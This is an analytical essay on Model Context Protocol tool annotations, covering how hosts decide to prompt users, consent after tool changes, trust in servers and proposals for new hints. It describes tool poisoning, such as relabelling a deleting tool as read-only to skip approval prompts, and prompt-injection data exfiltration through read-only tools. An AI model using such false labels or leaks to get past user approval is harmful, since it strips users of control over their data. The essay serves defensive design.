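The maintainers acknowledge the problem in one place, the discussion of stolen sessions in *Security Best Practices*. It warns that after a change notice a client could have tools "that they were not aware were enabled". Its remedies concern how servers protect sessions. The Coalition for Secure AI lists altered definitions delivered through `tools/list` as a threat specific to MCP, which it calls tool poisoning. It lists schema tampering separately, since an attacker could add hidden parameters or harmful default values while the tool still appears compatible.

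### When delete_note becomes "read-only"

Suppose the user approved `delete_note` when its description was "Permanently deletes one note, given its ID" and chose to allow it always. A week later the host fetches a list in which these fields are different:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Checks whether a note is out of date, given its ID.",
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
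}
```

The title and input schema are unchanged. The developer may have made the tool harmless and kept the old name so existing setups would still work, or the code may still delete notes and the new text may be false. The list doesn't show the host which is true.

The one absolute requirement here is that the host MUST consider the annotation untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The user's approval of the installation doesn't settle whether this server is trusted, so an ordinary host shouldn't move `delete_note` into a group of read-only tools that run without a prompt. The host also still SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show them the inputs. But it doesn't have to tell the user that the definition changed or withdraw the standing permission, so it can continue to send deletions under an approval the user gave for the earlier definition.

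A careful host would store the whole definition with the approval and record which server it came from. If the definition in a new tool list differed, the host would suspend the standing permission and, at the next call, show the old and new text together and ask again. If nobody answered, it would not send the call. The host should compare each new definition with the version the user approved, not the last version fetched, because otherwise small changes could add up to a large one that nobody had approved.

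Hosts don't yet seem to ask for approval again when a tool changes. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined what eight clients and scanners do when an approved tool's schema starts to accept more than before. Six didn't ask for approval again, and the researchers couldn't determine what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do. Visual Studio Code, for example, ties the approval to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the schema changes. The researchers ran only four of the products and relied on source code or documentation for the others.

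### How often a careful host would ask

Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an argument to its `execute_command` tool for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a developer would call the update compatible. But a user who had approved the tool with one shell in mind had now, in effect, approved its use with any shell.

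Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 public servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and counted how often different rules would trigger a consent prompt for a tool the user already had. Their own rule, SchemaCaps, triggers a prompt when the new schema might let the model send values it couldn't send before, or when a server stops marking a tool as read-only.

| When the host asks again | Approvals requested | Asks about the new `delete_note`? |
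|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | Yes |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 | No |
| Under SchemaCaps | 645 | No |
| When old calls might stop working | 617 | No |

Only the most demanding rule catches the `delete_note` example. SchemaCaps ignores changes that affect only the description, and it requires consent when a tool loses a read-only claim but not when it gains one. This makes sense for detecting tools that have openly gained power. But if a host skips prompts for read-only tools, gaining the claim is the dangerous change because it removes the prompt.

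The 2,004 approvals average about 51 per server over 21 months, which is a lot for people who already approve most prompts without reading them. But each changed tool counts separately, and one release can change dozens of tools. A host that combined each update's changes into a single dialog would have asked at most 565 times, once for each pair of successive releases in the sample. It could also ask separately only about tools with a standing permission. If the user still approves every call to a tool, a note in the next prompt that its description has changed would probably be enough.

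ChatGPT, by contrast, uses a "frozen" snapshot of an approved app's tools, according to a reply in *MCP App updates / notification*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. An administrator has to refresh and republish the app before changes take effect, and users may get errors in the meantime if the server has changed in an incompatible way. The snapshot prevents a new description from taking effect under an old approval, but ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when an app needs review.

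A snapshot fixes only the definition. According to another thread on the forum, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, tool calls still go to the developer's live server, where the code can change at any time. In one of their staged tests, Ameur and colleagues changed a tool's behaviour but kept its schema identical, and none of the rules they tried detected the change.

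## What the tool annotations say

The optional fields in a tool's `annotations` block are a display name and four true-or-false hints that describe how the tool behaves. Some hosts use one of these hints, `readOnlyHint`, to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation, so marking `delete_note` as read-only is dangerous. The uses in this table assume that the annotations come from a trusted server.

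| Field | Question it answers | If omitted | What a host can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | What name should the user see? | No title | Show it in prompts and menus |
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Can the tool do more than add things? | true | Show a warning before the call if true |
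| `idempotentHint` | Is a repeated call without further effect? | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside entities? | true | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

### The five fields

Tools now also have a title outside the annotations, and Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations*, a page for the official PHP SDK, describes the annotation title as deprecated for display. According to the protocol's schema reference, hosts should show the tool's own title if it has one, otherwise the annotation title, and the programmatic name if it has neither.

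A true `readOnlyHint` means that the tool doesn't modify its environment. *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the Model Context Protocol's official C# SDK, defines a read-only tool as one that has no side effects beyond the computing resources it uses and doesn't create, update or delete data "in any system".

For a tool that makes changes, `destructiveHint` separates destructive updates from purely additive ones. A false value means that the tool only adds, not that its changes are small or unlikely to cause trouble.

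`idempotentHint` is mainly useful when a call is interrupted and the host has to decide whether to repeat it. If the connection breaks just after the host sends `add_note`, the host can't tell whether the server saved the note, and a second call might create a duplicate. Repeating a deletion is safer, because if note `n-204` is already gone, the second call returns an error and changes nothing. An idempotent tool can still do harm, since the first deletion may have been a mistake.

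`openWorldHint` describes a tool's reach. The C# reference gives web search as an example of an open world, with unpredictable or changing entities, and access to a memory store as an example of a closed one. The other hints mostly help a host decide what to do before a call, but this one also matters afterwards, because the result may contain text written by strangers. According to a March 2026 Model Context Protocol blog post, the meaning of "external" depends on where the server runs, and could be anything beyond the user's own machine or anything beyond the company network. The post advises treating whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

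### How the defaults combine

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only when a tool is not read-only. A read-only tool can't destroy anything, and calling it twice has no more effect than calling it once. `openWorldHint` matters either way, because a tool can read from the outside world as well as write to it.

Each omitted hint takes its own default. A tool with no annotations is treated as able to modify its environment, possibly destructive, unsafe to repeat and open-world. If the developer sets only `readOnlyHint: true`, the destructive and idempotent defaults no longer matter, but the host should still presume that the tool reaches outside entities. If the developer sets only `destructiveHint: false`, the remaining defaults still describe a tool that may make changes, including to outside entities.

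A host that fills in missing values with their defaults before making a decision can end up with contradictory annotations. For example, a tool marked only `readOnlyHint: true` would become both read-only and destructive, though the developer never wrote that. The host can avoid this by checking `readOnlyHint` first or by recording which values the server sent. The C# SDK allows the second option by storing each hint as true, false or unspecified.

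### Annotating the notes server

Suppose the notes server keeps everything in one folder on the user's machine. Its developer could annotate the three tools like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | true | false | true | false |
| `add_note` | false | false | false | false |
| `delete_note` | false | true | true | false |

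The `delete_note` row has the same annotations as an example from Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for building MCP servers. The example is a tool that deletes user accounts. According to the example's comments, deleting the same user twice has no additional effect, and the tool doesn't interact with external systems.

The closed-world label on `search_notes` is correct, since the tool reads only from the user's folder, but it is easy to misunderstand. A web page saved in that folder can still carry a prompt injection, and a host that checks only the output of open-world tools could miss it.

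The developer needs to write only the values that differ from the defaults, and the March post recommends setting those. olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, went further and added all four hints to each of the 18 tools in Everything, the project's own example server. Only one of those tools had any annotations before. Writing out every value is probably the better habit, because it shows that the developer considered each one and makes the tool less dependent on whether a host applies the defaults correctly.

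### How Codex CLI decides whether to prompt

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, turns these hints into a decision. By default, according to Yao and colleagues, who examined its source code for their November 2026 study, it prompts unless a tool is annotated in one of two ways:

- read-only and not destructive
- non-destructive and closed-world

Codex prompts if a tool is destructive, or if it can make changes and is open-world. It does not use the idempotent hint. The last column of this table applies an earlier version of the rule, from the early 2026 code change *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*.

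| Tool | Prompt in the November study? | Prompt under the early 2026 code? |
|---|---|---|
| `search_notes`, fully annotated | No | No |
| `add_note`, fully annotated | No | No |
| `add_note`, with `openWorldHint` omitted | Yes | No |
| `delete_note`, fully annotated | Yes | Yes |
| A tool with no hints set | Yes | No |

The third row is the most likely to surprise a developer. The developer has correctly marked `add_note` as non-destructive, but Codex still prompts because the annotations don't mark the tool as closed-world. Adding `openWorldHint: false` removes the prompt.

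The early code used the same logic but treated omitted fields differently. The rule in the November study requires approval when hints are omitted, whereas the early code required it only if the server had explicitly set `destructiveHint` to true, or `readOnlyHint` to false and `openWorldHint` to true. A developer could therefore avoid every prompt by writing no hints, which is the opposite of what the specification's defaults are meant to achieve.

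OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* is less clear about omitted fields. It states that a destructive tool call always requires approval when the tool "advertises a destructive annotation", but it doesn't explain what happens when a tool has no annotations. The word "advertises" suggests that only an explicit true value overrides the read-only hint, so if a tool is marked read-only and omits `destructiveHint`, the default value alone should not trigger a prompt. A developer who wants to be certain can also set `destructiveHint: false`.

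A tool for sending messages shows why a non-destructive tool must also be closed-world to avoid the prompt. Sending a message to a supplier deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably call it additive, even though the user can't take the message back. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive, but the schema contrasts destructive updates with additive ones and doesn't clearly count either action as destructive. With the open-world condition, Codex prompts before sending the message, however the developer read the definition.

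Yao and colleagues also ran Codex with the `delete_note` tool on their test server. With a user present, Codex showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the call. With no user present, Codex refused the call because nobody could approve it.

Users can change the default. According to *Configuration* (Zeng, 2026), a setting for a particular tool takes precedence over a setting for its server, and the automatic rule applies only if neither exists. In July 2026, a stricter setting called "writes" was added for tools from connected apps. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, describes it as prompting for every tool that isn't marked read-only and for any tool marked destructive. It also removes the option of a standing approval, so the user must approve each write separately. Even the fully annotated `add_note` needs approval under this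 setting. The user answers more prompts, but a server can't avoid a prompt by wrongly marking a deletion as non-destructive.

### One label for every call

Suppose the developer adds a tool called `run_sql`, which runs any command the model writes in SQL, a language for working with databases. One call might list the titles of all notes without changing anything, and the next might erase the whole table. Both calls have the same annotations because they use the same tool.

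The server sends the annotations with the tool definition, before the model has written any arguments, so they have to cover every call the tool accepts. A tool is destructive if it *can* perform destructive updates, and read-only if it performs *only* read operations. Because `run_sql` can delete data, its correct annotations are `readOnlyHint: false` and `destructiveHint: true`, even when a particular call only reads.

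There is also a practical reason to label the tool by its worst-case call. If the developer labelled it by its typical call, which may well be a harmless lookup, a host could skip the prompt for all calls, including the rare one that erases the table. However, the worst-case label makes the host prompt for every lookup, which adds to the fatigue that leads people to approve prompts unread.

A better solution is to split the tool. The developer could offer `query_notes`, which connects to the database through an account without write permission, and a separate tool for changes. The read-only label on `query_notes` is then accurate because the database rejects any write. Checking that the command begins with `SELECT` would be weaker, since some databases let a `SELECT` statement call a function that changes data.

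An overwrite with version history is harder to classify. An `update_note` tool might replace a note's text but keep every earlier version. The change isn't purely additive, because it removes text from the note, but the user can restore the old text. By the schema's wording, `destructiveHint` should probably be true. Yao and colleagues classify tools by whether the loss is irreversible, so by their test this tool isn't destructive.

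If the study had applied the human checkers' view of what is reversible or harmless throughout, it would have classified about 12% fewer tools as destructive. An overwrite by `update_note` can become permanent if the server deletes old versions after 30 days, or if the model has another tool that can erase them. The developer should therefore set the hint to false only if the version history is dependable and the user can easily reach it. Even then, a host that warns users about overwrites would lose a useful signal. The schema has no hint for "reversible", which would describe the tool much better than either true or false.

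### Hints that contradict each other

A server can also mark a tool as both read-only and destructive. Under a strict reading of the definitions, the read-only hint takes precedence, because the destructive hint applies only to tools that make changes. A host that followed this reading would run the tool without asking the user to confirm.

Codex used to do this, and its developers had written a test to confirm that such a tool needed no approval. The early 2026 code change reversed both the behaviour and the test, so Codex now follows the destructive hint. This is safer because at least one of the two hints must be wrong, and an unnecessary prompt harms the user much less than an unexpected deletion.

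Yao and colleagues found that Visual Studio Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only and that a destructive hint did not affect that decision. A tool with both hints would therefore need approval in Codex but probably not in Visual Studio Code. Server developers can prevent this difference by checking for contradictory hints before they publish a tool.

### How a read-only tool can leak data

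The read-only hint means that a tool makes no changes, but the tool can still disclose information. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations* includes a tool called `fetch_stock_price`, which gets a price from an outside service. Its developer marks it as read-only and open-world. These labels are reasonable, but each call reveals to the service which share the user is interested in. A web search can reveal far more if the model puts private details in the query.

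Even this example is doubtful under the C# SDK's strict definition, because outside services often log the queries they receive, which creates data in some system. If logging counted as a side effect, hardly any tool that contacts an outside service could be read-only. Developers evidently use a looser definition, in which a tool is read-only if it changes nothing except such logs.

Codex doesn't prompt for `fetch_stock_price` by default, because the tool is marked read-only and not destructive, which is enough to skip the prompt whatever its open-world hint. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, users can block all the tools in an app that advertise an open-world hint, or all those that advertise a destructive one. Blocking open-world tools would stop the leak, but also every legitimate search. The reference mentions only tools that advertise the hint, so the setting may not block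 tools that omit it.

The risk also depends on which other tools the model can use. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send the data out. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

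Two read-only tools can be enough to leak private data. `search_notes` gives the model private notes and, if one of them is a saved web page, untrusted text as well. The model can then leak part of a private note by putting it in a query to a web search tool. Both tools have accurate labels and neither changes anything, so Codex's default rule would allow both calls without asking.

A host could use `openWorldHint` to detect when a session combines closed-world tools that read data with open-world tools that can send it out. It might then ask for approval, or block open-world tools once the model has read something private. But none of the current hints identifies private data. `search_notes` is closed-world, but so is a tool that looks up public holidays in a fixed table.

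By March 2026, the community had made five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. One, written by GitHub and OpenAI, concerns trust and sensitivity, and another would mark unsafe output. An interest group is also considering whether servers should annotate individual results, so that `search_notes` could mark a saved web page as untrusted without marking every note. It is also considering whether some annotations should depend on the particular call, so that `run_sql` could have one label for a lookup and another for a deletion. According to its charter, the group can only make recommendations, and any change to the specification has to go through the project's usual proposal process.

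## Why annotations are untrusted and what could make them reliable

A developer can set `readOnlyHint: true` on `delete_note`, and the server will send that value to every host that asks for its tools. Nothing in the protocol checks the value against the tool's code. The tools page of Model Context Protocol revision 2026-07-28 therefore has a requirement for hosts: clients MUST consider tool annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

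The requirement covers the whole annotations block, including the display title. The page doesn't define a trusted server or specify what a host must do with an untrusted annotation. One host might discard an untrusted hint while another shows it to the user as the server's own claim, and both would comply.

The protocol's schema reference is more direct about how clients should act. It says they "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers, and the protocol's C# SDK repeats the sentence. Skipping a confirmation prompt is clearly such a decision, and so is retrying a failed call because the server marked the tool idempotent. Sorting tools under headings on a settings page probably isn't, since no call depends on it. But "should" is lower case here, so the sentence is advice, and only the vaguer sentence on the tools page binds a host.

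### How the annotations became hints

Revision 2025-03-26 of the specification introduced annotations. A month earlier, bilby91 (2025), in *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool*, had suggested a single flag for tools that need the user's explicit confirmation before they run. The revision instead included four hints about a tool's behaviour, and reviewers of that design questioned how a host could use them.

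Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, thought the information in annotations would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it knew to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title but especially those that describe how a tool operates. The maintainers' March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, which quotes both, describes the outcome as a compromise. The specification calls every annotation a hint, treats it as untrusted by default, and lets each host decide how much weight to give it based on what the host knows about the server.

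The schema's "should never" wording largely retains Hosmer's position. Spahr-Summers's question has a clear answer only for trusted servers, so much depends on what "trusted" means.

The March post treats titles as less risky than Hosmer did. It counts a title as useful even from an untrusted server, because the worst result is a bad display name. That seems to understate the risk in a confirmation prompt. If the server gives `delete_note` the title "Search notes" and the host shows only the title, the user may allow a deletion thinking it is a search. Showing the programmatic name next to the title helps if the developer was careless, but a dishonest developer would have chosen a misleading name too.

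### The cost of believing a false label

Suppose a host asks the user to confirm every call unless a tool's annotations indicate that it can skip the prompt. If a server wrongly marks `delete_note` as read-only and the host relies on that annotation, the call deletes the note without giving the user a chance to refuse. Wrongly marking `search_notes` as destructive is just as easy a mistake, but it only adds an unnecessary prompt.

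Suppose that answering a prompt takes five seconds and a deleted note takes an hour to rewrite. If the user would catch every bad call, prompting saves time overall when more than one in 720 calls to supposedly read-only tools is really a deletion. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, however, testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous requests. At that rate, prompting saves time only when more than about one call in 98 is a deletion. Inattention therefore weakens the case for prompting, though many losses would take far more than an hour to repair.

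A calculation like this works for honest mistakes, which happen at a fairly steady rate, but not for an attacker, who can put the false label on exactly the tool that does the damage and wait until the user relies on the server. A long record of accurate labels from an unknown server is therefore weak evidence that the label on its next call will be accurate.

False warnings also cause harm. A server that marks all of its tools as destructive adds more prompts, and Anthropic's testers missed more of the dangerous requests as the prompts mounted up. One over-cautious server can thus make the user less careful with the prompts for every other server. This is a reason to show fewer and better prompts, but it doesn't justify trusting unknown servers' claims that their tools are harmless.

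### Whether a host may heed only the warnings

A host could compromise by acting on an untrusted server's cautionary hints and ignoring its reassuring ones. The requirement on the tools page seems to allow this, because a host can heed a warning without trusting its source. The compromise is harder to reconcile with the schema's advice against basing decisions about tool use on untrusted servers' annotations, which has no exception for cautionary hints. A host that adds a prompt because an untrusted server marked a tool as destructive is making such a decision.

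The defaults resolve the conflict for most hosts. Each hint defaults to its cautious value, so a tool without annotations already counts as destructive and open-world. A host that ignores an untrusted server's annotations and applies the defaults will prompt before `delete_note` whether the server marks it destructive, marks it read-only or leaves it unannotated. This host makes the same decision as one that acts only on annotations that warn of risk, and it follows the schema's advice exactly.

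The two policies differ when a host runs tools without asking by default. There, an explicit `destructiveHint: true` may be the only signal before a deletion, and ignoring it would leave the user worse off. A developer who adds a prompt because of the hint departs from the advice but surely serves its purpose. The bigger problem for this host is that a dishonest server will leave the warning out. The flag that bilby91 proposed would have had the same limit in any host that prompted only for flagged tools.

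It is safest for the client to decide whether to prompt the user without using annotations, then let only a trusted server's hints remove the prompt. Untrusted hints can still inform the user. For example, a prompt could include the line "The server describes this tool as destructive", which makes clear that the claim comes from the server. The March post recommends using untrusted annotations for the user interface and relying on deterministic controls for guarantees. It also reports that no MCP client at the time displayed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them.

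### What could make a server trusted

Since the specification leaves "trusted" undefined, each host needs its own grounds for believing a server.

| Ground for trust | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The user installed the server | Someone wanted to use it | Whether anyone judged its labels |
| A directory reviewed it | It passed certain checks on a certain date | Later changes, and anything outside the checks |
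| The same company runs the host and the server | The company can inspect and correct the code | Whether its developers labelled the tools correctly |
| A known party signed a statement about it | Who vouches for the server | How its tools behave, unless the signer tested them |

Installation is the most common reason for trusting a server, and the weakest. According to the March post, most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no further distinctions. But when a user approves a local server's launch command, the host hasn't yet received any tool definitions, so the user can't have judged the annotations. Also, a host gets annotations only from servers that someone has added, so if adding a server made it trusted, the MUST on the tools page would apply to almost nothing.

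A directory can choose to look more closely. The server directory Glama scores listed tools on several qualities, including whether the description discloses side effects or destructive behaviour. On the page for a server with 100 tools, one tool scores two out of five for this, with a remark that it has no annotations. Missing annotations only lower a score, whereas Glama blocks the installation of a server that has no licence file. Because the criterion rewards disclosure, a tool falsely labelled `readOnlyHint: true` might well score better than one with no annotations, unless someone compares the labels with the code.

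A stricter directory could run each tool in a test account and check whether any data changed. This would catch many mistakes, but it would miss a tool that deletes something only for unusual inputs, or a server designed to act harmlessly only during review. The operator of a remote server can also replace its code after the review, so the directory would have to repeat the test and record which version each result applies to.

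A company can trust annotations more when it runs both the client and the server. In the March post's example, an enterprise that runs its own servers behind a login can base policy on annotations, since the people who write the labels and the people who rely on them share an employer and can read the same code. For a person who installs a random server from the internet, annotations are "informational at best". Stacklok, which offers software for managing MCP servers, makes a related argument in *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*. It expects teams that already have a trust model to benefit from new annotations immediately, while others will have to retrofit one. However, even an internal server may only pass requests on to an outside service whose code the company can't inspect.

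### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signatures are the most technical answer. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a system from the company Enclawed in which a server publishes a short signed statement at a fixed web address. Before the first tool call, the host fetches the statement and works through a series of checks:

- The signer's key is on a list that the host's operator fixed in advance, and it has not expired.
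- The operator allows this signer to vouch for the level of sensitive data the server claims it can handle.
- The signature matches the statement.
- The claimed level is high enough for the data the host wants to send.
- The server's address is one the statement permits, if the statement restricts addresses.

If any check fails, the strict version of the software refuses the connection, while the permissive version warns and continues. A server can't raise its own level, because the host's list sets the limit for each signer.

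The signed statement contains the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, along with a few technical fields, but not its tool annotations. A valid signature shows that a known party vouches for the server and for the level of data it may receive, but it is no evidence that `delete_note` is read-only. Signing the full tool definitions as well would prove that nobody had altered the labels since the signer saw them, but it would be evidence that they are accurate only if the signer had checked them.

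Metere recognises the gap and treats admitting a server as a separate step from trusting its tools. Each server has a closed list of tools the model may use, and the host refuses calls to any other. Google's Gmail server, for instance, publishes no Enclawed statement, so a signed extension supplied with the software registers it and permits only listed tools, such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`. If a prompt injection makes the model request `delete_everything`, the host refuses before anything reaches the network, even if the server offers that tool. This works without annotations because a person has already chosen the permitted tools by name. But it relies on those tools doing what their names suggest, and Metere states that the system does not by itself stop a malicious server from misbehaving through them.

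### Honest servers with wrong labels

All of these grounds concern who is behind a server, but honest developers also mislabel tools. A developer might mark `get_message` as read-only and forget that opening a message also marks it as read. Another might correctly label a tool as read-only, then add an `archive` argument a year later without updating the label.

So a host that trusts a server's honesty still has reason to limit what a wrong label can do, and one way is to restrict the server's permissions. Under the current specification, a server's list of tools MAY depend on the authorization that comes with the request, so a server can offer only the tools that the user's granted permissions allow. If a user connects a mail account with read-only permission, and the mail service enforces that limit, a mislabelled tool can't delete a message, so the host doesn't need to rely on the server's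 label.

Some users seem to want this kind of restriction. About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turned on its read-only mode, which the March post calls the closest existing equivalent to filtering tools by their annotations.

### How many tools have annotations

Annotations must exist before their accuracy matters. Two studies from the summer of 2026 measured how often tools have them, on different kinds of server.

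Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled servers at random to avoid the usual bias towards those that are popular or known to work. The official registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. Afsar drew 400 from the 7,258 active ones that run locally and come as JavaScript packages, using a published seed so that others could repeat the draw. A program launched each server once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything, and requested its list of tools. Of the 400 servers, 195 started properly, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two were no longer available as packages.

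Of the 2,766 tools on the working servers, 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. In an earlier set of 24 hand-picked servers, measured with the same instrument, 41.5% of tools had none. Afsar attributes the difference to the reference servers in that set, which tend to have annotations. Even the project's own Everything server had hardly any annotations until olaservo's change in May 2026.

Developers evidently decide about annotations for a whole server at once. Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 (about 63%) annotated none. This server-level rate is probably steadier than the tool-level rate, because one server had 300 tools, and its developer's choice alone could move the tool-level rate by almost 11 percentage points.

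Remote servers look different. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the registry on 27 July 2026 and sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 remote servers in it. They received tools from 4,838 servers and recorded each of the four hints as true, false or missing. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint.

Much of that comes from one publisher, whose 1,274 servers supplied 45.0% of the tools in the census. Every one of those tools has all four hints set. Without this publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint falls to 52.8%, and the share with all four falls from 61.7% to 30.3%. The most common combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) drops from 39.9% of tools to 7.3%. Trofimov and Novikov call this combination the publisher's template, and they warn that a host can infer little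 from a field's presence about whether anyone chose its value.

| | Afsar | Trofimov and Novikov |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of server | Local, JavaScript packages | Remote |
| Selection | Random draw of 400 | All 9,234 in the registry |
| Servers that returned tools | 194 | 4,838 |
| Tools | 2,766 | 98,291 |
| Tools without any hint | 58.8% | 26.0%, or 47.2% without the largest publisher |

The census also shows that developers seldom warn that a tool is destructive. Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools they also marked as read-only, where the hint has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools had a value that applied, and 3.1%, or about 3,000 tools, were marked as destructive. Leaving out the largest publisher barely changes these last figures. Some of the remaining tools are certainly harmless, but others must be destructive tools whose developers wrote no hints and relied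 on the defaults. The census data can't be used to separate the two groups.

Neither study tested whether the labels were true. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, and Afsar called none that could have side effects. Their coverage is also incomplete. Local JavaScript packages made up 30.7% of the registry in August, a falling share, and nearly half of the remote servers returned no tools. The results are good evidence that a host will encounter many unlabelled tools, but they don't show how far it can rely on the labelled ones.

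A host that applies the cautious defaults faithfully has to treat more than half of the tools on typical local servers as potentially destructive, including many that only search. This may tempt hosts to ignore the defaults, and the March post reports that clients vary in how strictly they honour them.

### Proposals for new annotations

Changes to the protocol go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), design documents that the core maintainers accept or reject. In March 2026, five SEPs concerned new annotations or closely related topics.

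| SEP | Name | What it would add | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | How sensitive the data is, where it goes and how severe the outcome could be | Draft |
| 1984 | Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX | A broader set of labels for company policy and display | Draft |
| 1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | A flag for unsafe output | Proposal |
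| 1560 | `secretHint` | A flag concerning secrets | Proposal |
| 1487 | `trustedHint` | A flag concerning trust in the tool | Proposal |

SEP-1913 is the most developed proposal. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps while using MCP in production. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, by kapil8811, offers an experimental Python library for it. A server can use the library to declare that a tool handles medical, financial or personal data or login credentials. The library also covers where a tool's inputs and outputs go. With such labels, a host could recognise a tool that reads private data.

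`trustedHint` shows how hard it is to establish trust through annotations alone. If a server can set the flag on its own tools, a dishonest server can mark its tools as trusted, so a host can rely on the flag only if it already trusts the server. A flag set by a directory or a company administrator would be more reliable, but hosts would need a way to verify who set it.

The five proposals have made little visible progress since March. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, set up an interest group to consider them together, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, who also wrote SEP-1913. The group's initial agenda included SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 but none of the three single-flag proposals. It also included SEP-1862, on checks before a tool call, and SEP-2417, on which model a tool works best with. An index of proposals from Model Context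 Protocol, with entries from as late as October 2026, lists only final or accepted proposals and contains none of the five, so none of them had been approved by then.

The approval process has also become longer. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsor, normally a working group, before its formal review. An interest group can't sponsor a proposal, but it can start a working group that does. A proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, and its authors have to find one to revive it.

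The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November 2026 confirms that older proposals remain valid, but they too need a sponsor before their next review. The next specification release is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals must be finished two and a half months earlier. Behavioural tool annotations are not among the roadmap's priorities. Its item on "primitive annotations" concerns labels for the intended audience and priority of content, and the maintainers may abolish those labels. Proposals outside the priority areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard, so the March release looks unlikely to include new safety hints.

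### Hints and contracts

The March post sets out five tentative questions for judging a new annotation. The most practical is what a host would do differently because of it, since an annotation that changes no decision probably doesn't belong in the protocol. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner raised this about an early draft of SEP-1984, writing that it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently.

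Developers can also put information about a tool in the `_meta` field of its definition instead of in annotations, using their own labels, such as `com.example/cost-centre`. This works well when one company writes both the host and the server, and it lets developers try an idea before proposing it to everyone. An ordinary host won't recognise these labels, so they can't change its behaviour.

The maintainers also ask whether an annotation needs trust to be useful, and whether it is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract has to be true. If a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox, because a true-or-false field can't block the tool.

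By this standard, `readOnlyHint` is an awkward case. Its most common use is to skip a prompt, which the post concedes makes sense only if the host trusts the hint. The host then relies on it as a guarantee, though nothing enforces it. `destructiveHint: true` meets the standard more easily, since a wrong value only causes an unnecessary prompt. Yao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their coding guide, which grades how servers guard destructive tools. They classify a server that only sets the destructive hint as "annotation only", a separate tier from servers that ask a person to confirm.

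A contract could add protection against duplicate payments. Suppose the connection breaks just after a call to `pay_invoice`, and a second attempt might pay twice. With `idempotentHint: true`, the server asserts that repeating the call is safe. Trofimov and Novikov discuss a stronger alternative, an idempotency key, which is an identifier that the host sends with the payment and again with any retry. A server that has already handled that key returns the original result instead of paying again.

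Trofimov and Novikov examined eight kinds of failure like this one, in which an action happens twice, survives a cancelled task or depends on something later withdrawn. The existing hints provide part of the information needed for only one of them, the duplicated action. No hint specifies how to undo an action or check whether it took place. They also recommend that software distinguish between established, assumed and unknown properties, which would work equally well for confirmation prompts. A host could skip the prompt for a tool established to be read-only and keep it for one whose read-only label it only assumes is correct.

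A contract helps only if the server follows it, and Trofimov and Novikov leave tools with false declarations outside their model. A precise contract is easier to test than a vague one, because a developer can send the same key twice and count the payments. The host still needs a control that the server can't influence to guard against a server that behaves well only during tests.

### Risk from combinations of tools

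The remaining question in the March post is whether an annotation helps a host reason about tools in combination. Users routinely connect several servers, so the three parts of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) may come from different developers, who each labelled their own tools correctly but never saw the others. In the post's example, the danger of a tool that searches email depends on what else the model can call.

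A host has access to the whole session, so it could keep track of what has happened. Suppose a user asks the assistant to look up new delivery dates on a supplier's website, compare them with private notes and write to the supplier. The host would ask for approval only when the session combines all three conditions: content from an outside source, private data and external communication.

| Next call | Has the model read private data? | Has it read untrusted text? | Can this call send data out? | Host's decision |
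|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | No | No | Yes | Allow |
| `search_notes` | No | Yes | No | Allow |
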